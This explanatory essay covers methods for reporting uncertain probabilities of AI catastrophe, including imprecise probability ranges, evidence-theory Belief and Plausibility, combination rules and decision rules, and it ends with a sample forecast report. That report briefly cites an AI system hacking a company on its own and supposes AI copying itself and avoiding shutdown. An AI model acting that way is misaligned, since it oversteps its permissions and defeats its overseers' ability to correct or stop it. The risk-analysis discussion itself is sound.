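People who avoid numbers usually use vague phrases instead. Tetlock said at a June 2026 conference that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, so a forecaster who uses the phrase is hard to prove wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Two officials might both call extinction by AI "a real risk" when one means 0.1% and the other 20%. If they write down their numbers, they will see that they disagree and can look for the step in their reasoning that explains why. They can also check later whether they changed their minds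 when the evidence changed. The numbers don't have to be accurate to be useful in these ways, but other people may still trust them too much.

As an alternative, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should be good ones in that case too. A precaution that costs 3 and has other benefits worth 4, such as better protection against ordinary hackers, is worth buying at any probability of catastrophe. If the other benefits are worth only 1, and the precaution would prevent a catastrophic loss of 100, it is worth buying when the probability is above 2%. A government that accepts only policies that would help even if the risk were negligible would reject it even at 50%, when the expected benefit is 48 more than the cost.

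### Reporting a range

Someone who can't defend a single probability may be able to defend a lower and an upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a person's beliefs as a committee whose members each assign different probabilities. The person reports the lowest and highest probabilities that members assign to the catastrophe. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

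The statistician Peter Walley developed a version for events with a record of past trials. Like Laplace's rule, it adds imaginary years to the record, but it leaves open what happened in them. If the event occurred in *a* of the past *n* years, and there are *s* imaginary years, its probability next year lies between

*a*/(*n* + *s*) and (*a* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

The lower limit assumes that the event happened in none of the imaginary years, and the upper limit assumes that it happened in all of them. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, suggests a value of 1 or 2 for *s*, the model's strength, and the table uses 2.

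| Record | Lower limit | Laplace's rule | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 80 trials, no events | 0 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 800 trials, no events | 0 | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| 81 trials, 1 event | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Unlike Laplace's estimate, this range doesn't depend on how people list the possible outcomes. With Laplace's method, dividing nuclear wars into limited and all-out ones raised the probability of a nuclear war next year from 1.2% to 2.4%. Walley's range is 0 to 2.4% either way, because there are still only two imaginary years. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley (1996) made this independence a requirement for predicting the colour of a marble from a bag when nobody knows which colours are inside.

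The range widens quickly as the forecast period gets longer. After 80 years without a nuclear war, the probability of one in the next 50 years is anywhere from 0 to 62%. For superintelligence, which has no record, the range is 0 to 100% over any period. That range accurately reflects a total lack of data, but any other event without a record, however harmless or absurd, would have the same range.

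#### When evidence can't narrow the range

A strength of 2 is itself an assumption. Someone who claims to know nothing, and so allows any strength, would never learn anything. One member of the committee might start with a million imaginary years and a nuclear war in half of them. After 800 real years without a war, this member would still put the probability of war next year at 49.96%. Other members can hold just as firmly to any other number, so the committee's range stays at 0 to 100% however long the peace lasts.

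The same thing happens with a single hypothesis, such as that AI will be hard to control. If the committee's opinions initially cover every probability from 0 to 100%, they still do after any inconclusive test result. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Walley thought it unsurprising, since complete ignorance is a trivial state of mind, and recommended starting with a slightly less extreme set of opinions.

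Suppose the committee members' starting probabilities range from 1% to 99%. A piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the hypothesis changes the range to between 2.9% and 99.7%, which is barely narrower. After ten independent pieces of the same strength, every member is above 99.8%. The committee can learn only because somebody ruled out starting points below 1%, and there may be no better reason for choosing 1% than for choosing a single starting number.

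#### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can also widen a range, an effect philosophers call *dilation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example by the philosopher Roger White. It works with any claim you know nothing about, such as the claim that a new AI model is safe. Someone who knows whether the model is safe takes a fair coin and writes the true word, "safe" or "unsafe", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They paint over the heads and tails markings, toss the coin, and show you that it landed with "safe" facing up.

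Before you looked, the probability of heads was exactly 50%. The coin shows heads if and only if "safe" is the true word, so the probability of heads is now the same as your probability that the model is safe. If that probability is the whole range from 0 to 100%, so is the probability of heads. Seeing "unsafe" would have widened the range just as much.

White objects that if you know your estimate will end up as the range 0 to 100% whatever you see, starting at 50% makes no sense. Defenders of ranges reply that every member of the committee has updated correctly. The members now disagree about the coin because they already disagreed about the model.

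### Reporting the strength of the evidence

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes using evidence theory to measure separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

Lohn explains *Belief* and *Plausibility* with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. The Belief in rolling a star is the weight of the evidence for it, which is 1/6 because you know of one star. The Plausibility is one minus the weight of the evidence against it. You know of two blank faces, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference between the two, 3/6, is ignorance. Lohn writes the evidence for, the evidence against and the unknown as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

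In ordinary probability, whatever you don't assign to an event goes to its opposite, but evidence theory doesn't require this. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect of murder. The Belief in the suspect's guilt is 80%, but the Belief in his innocence is zero, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation gives no information either way.

A probability of 25% for an AI catastrophe could therefore describe very different states of knowledge. The triplet might be [0.25, 0.75, 0], from an expert who thinks nothing important remains unknown, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from an expert with almost no evidence, for whom the catastrophe has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn shows that even the worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration, who gave probabilities of 25% and 0.1%, could have had the same Belief in a catastrophe and disagreed only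 about how much evidence there is against one. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for their Beliefs.

#### Two experts, several answers

In Lohn's main example, one expert is 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and another is 20% confident. Before combining these estimates, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. Their combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, so the Belief in a catastrophe is 32% and its Plausibility is 100%.

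If they are evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly conflict. Multiplying their numbers gives three results:

- Both point to a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29.

*Dempster's rule* discards the contradictory cases and divides the probabilities of the rest by 0.71 so they add up to one. Belief and Plausibility are then both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. *Yager's rule* counts the contradictory cases as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

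Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% to ignorance.

| What the experts' remaining confidence means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
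| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule treats the experts as independent sources of evidence and counts any estimate below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. Like extremising, it can therefore move the answer the wrong way when both experts started from a low probability. If the experts have read the same articles, their estimates are not independent, and Lohn recommends a form of averaging instead.

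#### Turning the evidence back into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the evidence for the event (C) by all the evidence (C + N), ignoring the unknown part. For the die, this gives (1/6)/(3/6), or 1/3, which amounts to assuming that the hidden faces are like the visible ones. An expert who knows nothing has the triplet [0, 0, 1], so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

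The formula also gives bad results near total ignorance. If an expert has even the slightest evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives a probability of 100%.

Splitting the unknown part equally between the two outcomes avoids this. The probability is then C plus half the unknown part, which gives 1/2 for total ignorance and 1/6 + 3/12, or 5/12, for the die. For the expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it gives 49.9%, compared with 25% under Lohn's formula. But an equal split is the principle of indifference again, so the answer depends on which outcomes people list. If each hidden face could equally well have a star, a moon or nothing, the probability of a star is 1/6 + 3/18, or 1/3. An analyst who reports only the Belief and the Plausibility doesn't have to choose how to split the unknown part, but can't then calculate an expected loss.

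#### Zadeh's paradox

Dempster's rule can turn a remote possibility into a certainty. *Zadeh Example*, from the R package dst, works through a case devised by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. Another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the others and gives the tumour a Belief of 100%.

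Suppose one expert is 99% sure that AI will never become very powerful, another is 99% sure that it will become powerful and remain safe, and both assign the remaining 1% to catastrophe. Combining their estimates with Dempster's rule gives a 100% probability of catastrophe. If the analyst first merges the two safe outcomes into "no catastrophe", the same rule gives about 0.01%.

Allowing for the doctors' mistakes removes most of the paradox. If each doctor is 90% reliable, the Belief in a tumour is only 1%, and meningitis and concussion get 47% each. Yager's rule also avoids the false certainty. It gives the tumour a Belief of 0.01% and leaves almost everything unknown.

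#### Pearl's criticism

The computer scientist Judea Pearl objects to using Belief for decisions at all. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), he interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which is different from the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, but Belief measures only the probability that the evidence will rule out every other explanation.

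In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's probability of winning is 50%, but his Belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss would prove that he wins unless the filling is also known. If Paul learns the filling, whether it is ham or turkey, his Belief rises to 50%, because one result of the toss would now guarantee a win.

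A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can't expect every possible answer to a question to make them more confident. Someone who makes decisions using Belief can expect this, so they might pay to learn what is in the sandwich even though knowing makes no difference to their chances. Shafer (1992), who developed much of the theory, defends it with cases like the partially reliable witness, where the main uncertainty is whether to trust a source.

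Pearl still praises the theory for describing evidence much as people do. Lohn quotes this praise and admits that experts may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probability, which they have more practice estimating. He wants governments to ask two questions, one about the evidence for a catastrophe and one about the evidence against it. These questions are useful even to someone who never uses either rule to combine the answers.

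### Acting on a range

In a one-urn version of Ellsberg's experiment on known and unknown probabilities, the urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between a prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing blue, many people choose red. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow", many choose "blue or yellow".

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second that blue is more likely than red, because yellow wins either way. The choices make sense if probabilities can be ranges. Red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. "Blue or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, while "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3. People who judge each bet by its lowest probability of winning will choose red and then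 "blue or yellow".

Another explanation is that people suspect a trick, because in everyday life a person who offers a bet on an urn may know what is in it. Some experiments have also found that these choices are less common than researchers usually assume.

To see what different decision rules do with a range, suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is between 0.01% and 20%, the loss would be 100, and a precaution would avert it completely. Averaging uses the middle of the range, about 10%. The worst-case rule chooses the option whose expected loss would be smallest if the least favourable probability were correct. The precautionary rule buys the precaution whenever the top of the range is above some limit, such as 1 in 1,000, and ignores the price. (People use the name "precautionary principle" for many rules, and this is one of the strictest.)

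| Price of the precaution | Averaging | Worst case | Precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 15 | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| 25 | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |

#### Against averaging

Averaging the probabilities in a range requires weights, which the range doesn't include. Equal weight on every probability between 0.01% and 20% gives an average of 10%. Equal weight on each factor of ten gives 2.6%, and the precaution that costs 3 is no longer worth buying. For any disaster a government knew nothing about, the range would be 0 to 100%. If the government used the midpoint, 50%, it would have to spend up to half of the possible loss on prevention.

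Narayanan and Kapoor also object that an enormous loss can justify a precaution even when the probability is tiny. Some people count everyone who might ever be born as part of the loss from extinction. If that raises the loss from 100 to 3 billion, a precaution that costs 3 is worth buying at a probability of one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. The worst-case rule has the same problem because it also multiplies by the loss.

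#### Against the worst case

The worst-case rule depends only on the upper end of the range, which is usually the least certain part. Raising the upper limit from 20% to 30% would make the precaution that costs 25 worth buying, even if nobody thought 30% was likely.

The precaution may also cause a disaster itself. Suppose restricting AI averts the AI catastrophe but has an unknown probability, between 0 and 30%, of causing an equally bad one in some other way. With a price of 3, the worst case is an expected loss of 33 with the precaution and 20 without it, so someone following the rule would not buy the precaution. Under this rule, a campaigner on either side can win the argument by finding a frightening possibility that nobody can rule out.

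The worst-case rule can also make people avoid free information. A ticket that pays £1 if White's coin shows heads is worth 50p before you look at the coin. After you look, the lowest probability of heads is zero, so someone who uses the rule would value the ticket at nothing and would therefore prefer not to look.

Someone who follows the worst-case rule can even turn down a guaranteed profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pair of bets, devised by the philosopher Adam Elga, on a coin of unknown bias. One loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet has a worst-case expected loss of £10, so someone who applies the rule to them separately refuses both. Together, they pay £5 whichever way the coin lands. Someone who applies the rule to both bets at once accepts the pair, but governments usually make such decisions one at a time, often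 in different departments.

#### Against the precautionary rule

Someone following the precautionary rule would pay 25 for protection that isn't worth it at any probability in the range, since even a 20% risk is an expected loss of only 20. The rule can also contradict itself. If fast AI development might cause a catastrophe and slow development might leave the world without a vaccine that would prevent one, the rule forbids both.

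A more modest approach is to choose an option only if it is better at every probability in the range. This rules out the precaution that costs 25 and would approve one that costs less than 0.01. For costs in between, neither option is better at every probability, so the government has to decide which part of the range to take seriously, which means choosing weights after all.

### A model report

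Harford also warns that an accurate number may leave out what people most need to know. Planners at a large computer company once made careful forecasts of world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form it would take. They could have forecast the total exactly, Harford notes, without knowing whether customers would want the company's mainframes or laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two governments might both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2%, but one that expects a rogue system will need different precautions from one that expects terrorists to use AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two longtime sceptics of apocalyptic claims about technology, recommends examining the routes to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers.

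Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for this. A forecaster could meet most of these demands in half a page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | By the end of 2050, AI systems acting against the wishes of the people running them kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. This excludes deliberate misuse and takes likely government action into account. |
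| Number | 2% |
| Range | 0.5% if AI turns out to be easy to control, 8% if it turns out to be hard. The forecaster gives these accounts weights of 80% and 20%. |
| Main evidence for | An AI system has already hacked another company on its own, and no developer has a proven way to control superintelligence. |
| Main evidence against | No AI system has caused deaths on anything like this scale, and people would probably respond to smaller disasters first. |
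| Weakest point | The 80% and 20% are personal judgments. No data supports them directly. |
| Resilience | Low. One finding could more than double the number. |
| What would change it | If evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down, the number rises to 5%. If they don't, it falls to 1.7%. |

Readers can check that the parts are consistent. The number is (0.8 × 0.5%) + (0.2 × 8%), or 2%. The forecaster thinks evaluators have a 30% probability of making the finding if control is hard and 5% if it is easy, or 10% overall. The expected future estimate is therefore (0.1 × 5%) + (0.9 × 1.67%), which is also 2%. If it were 3%, at least one row would contain a mistake.

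Readers can also replace the parts they disagree with. Someone who accepts the two accounts but considers them equally likely gets a probability of 4.25%. For a government that would lose 100 in the catastrophe, that probability justifies a precaution costing 3, which wasn't worth buying at 2%.

A forecaster who can't defend any weights should leave out the 2% and report only the 0.5% and the 8%, with the evidence for each account. A precaution that costs less than 0.5 would be worth buying under either account, and one that costs more than 8 would not be worth buying under either. If the cost is in between, the government would have to judge for itself how likely AI is to be hard to control.
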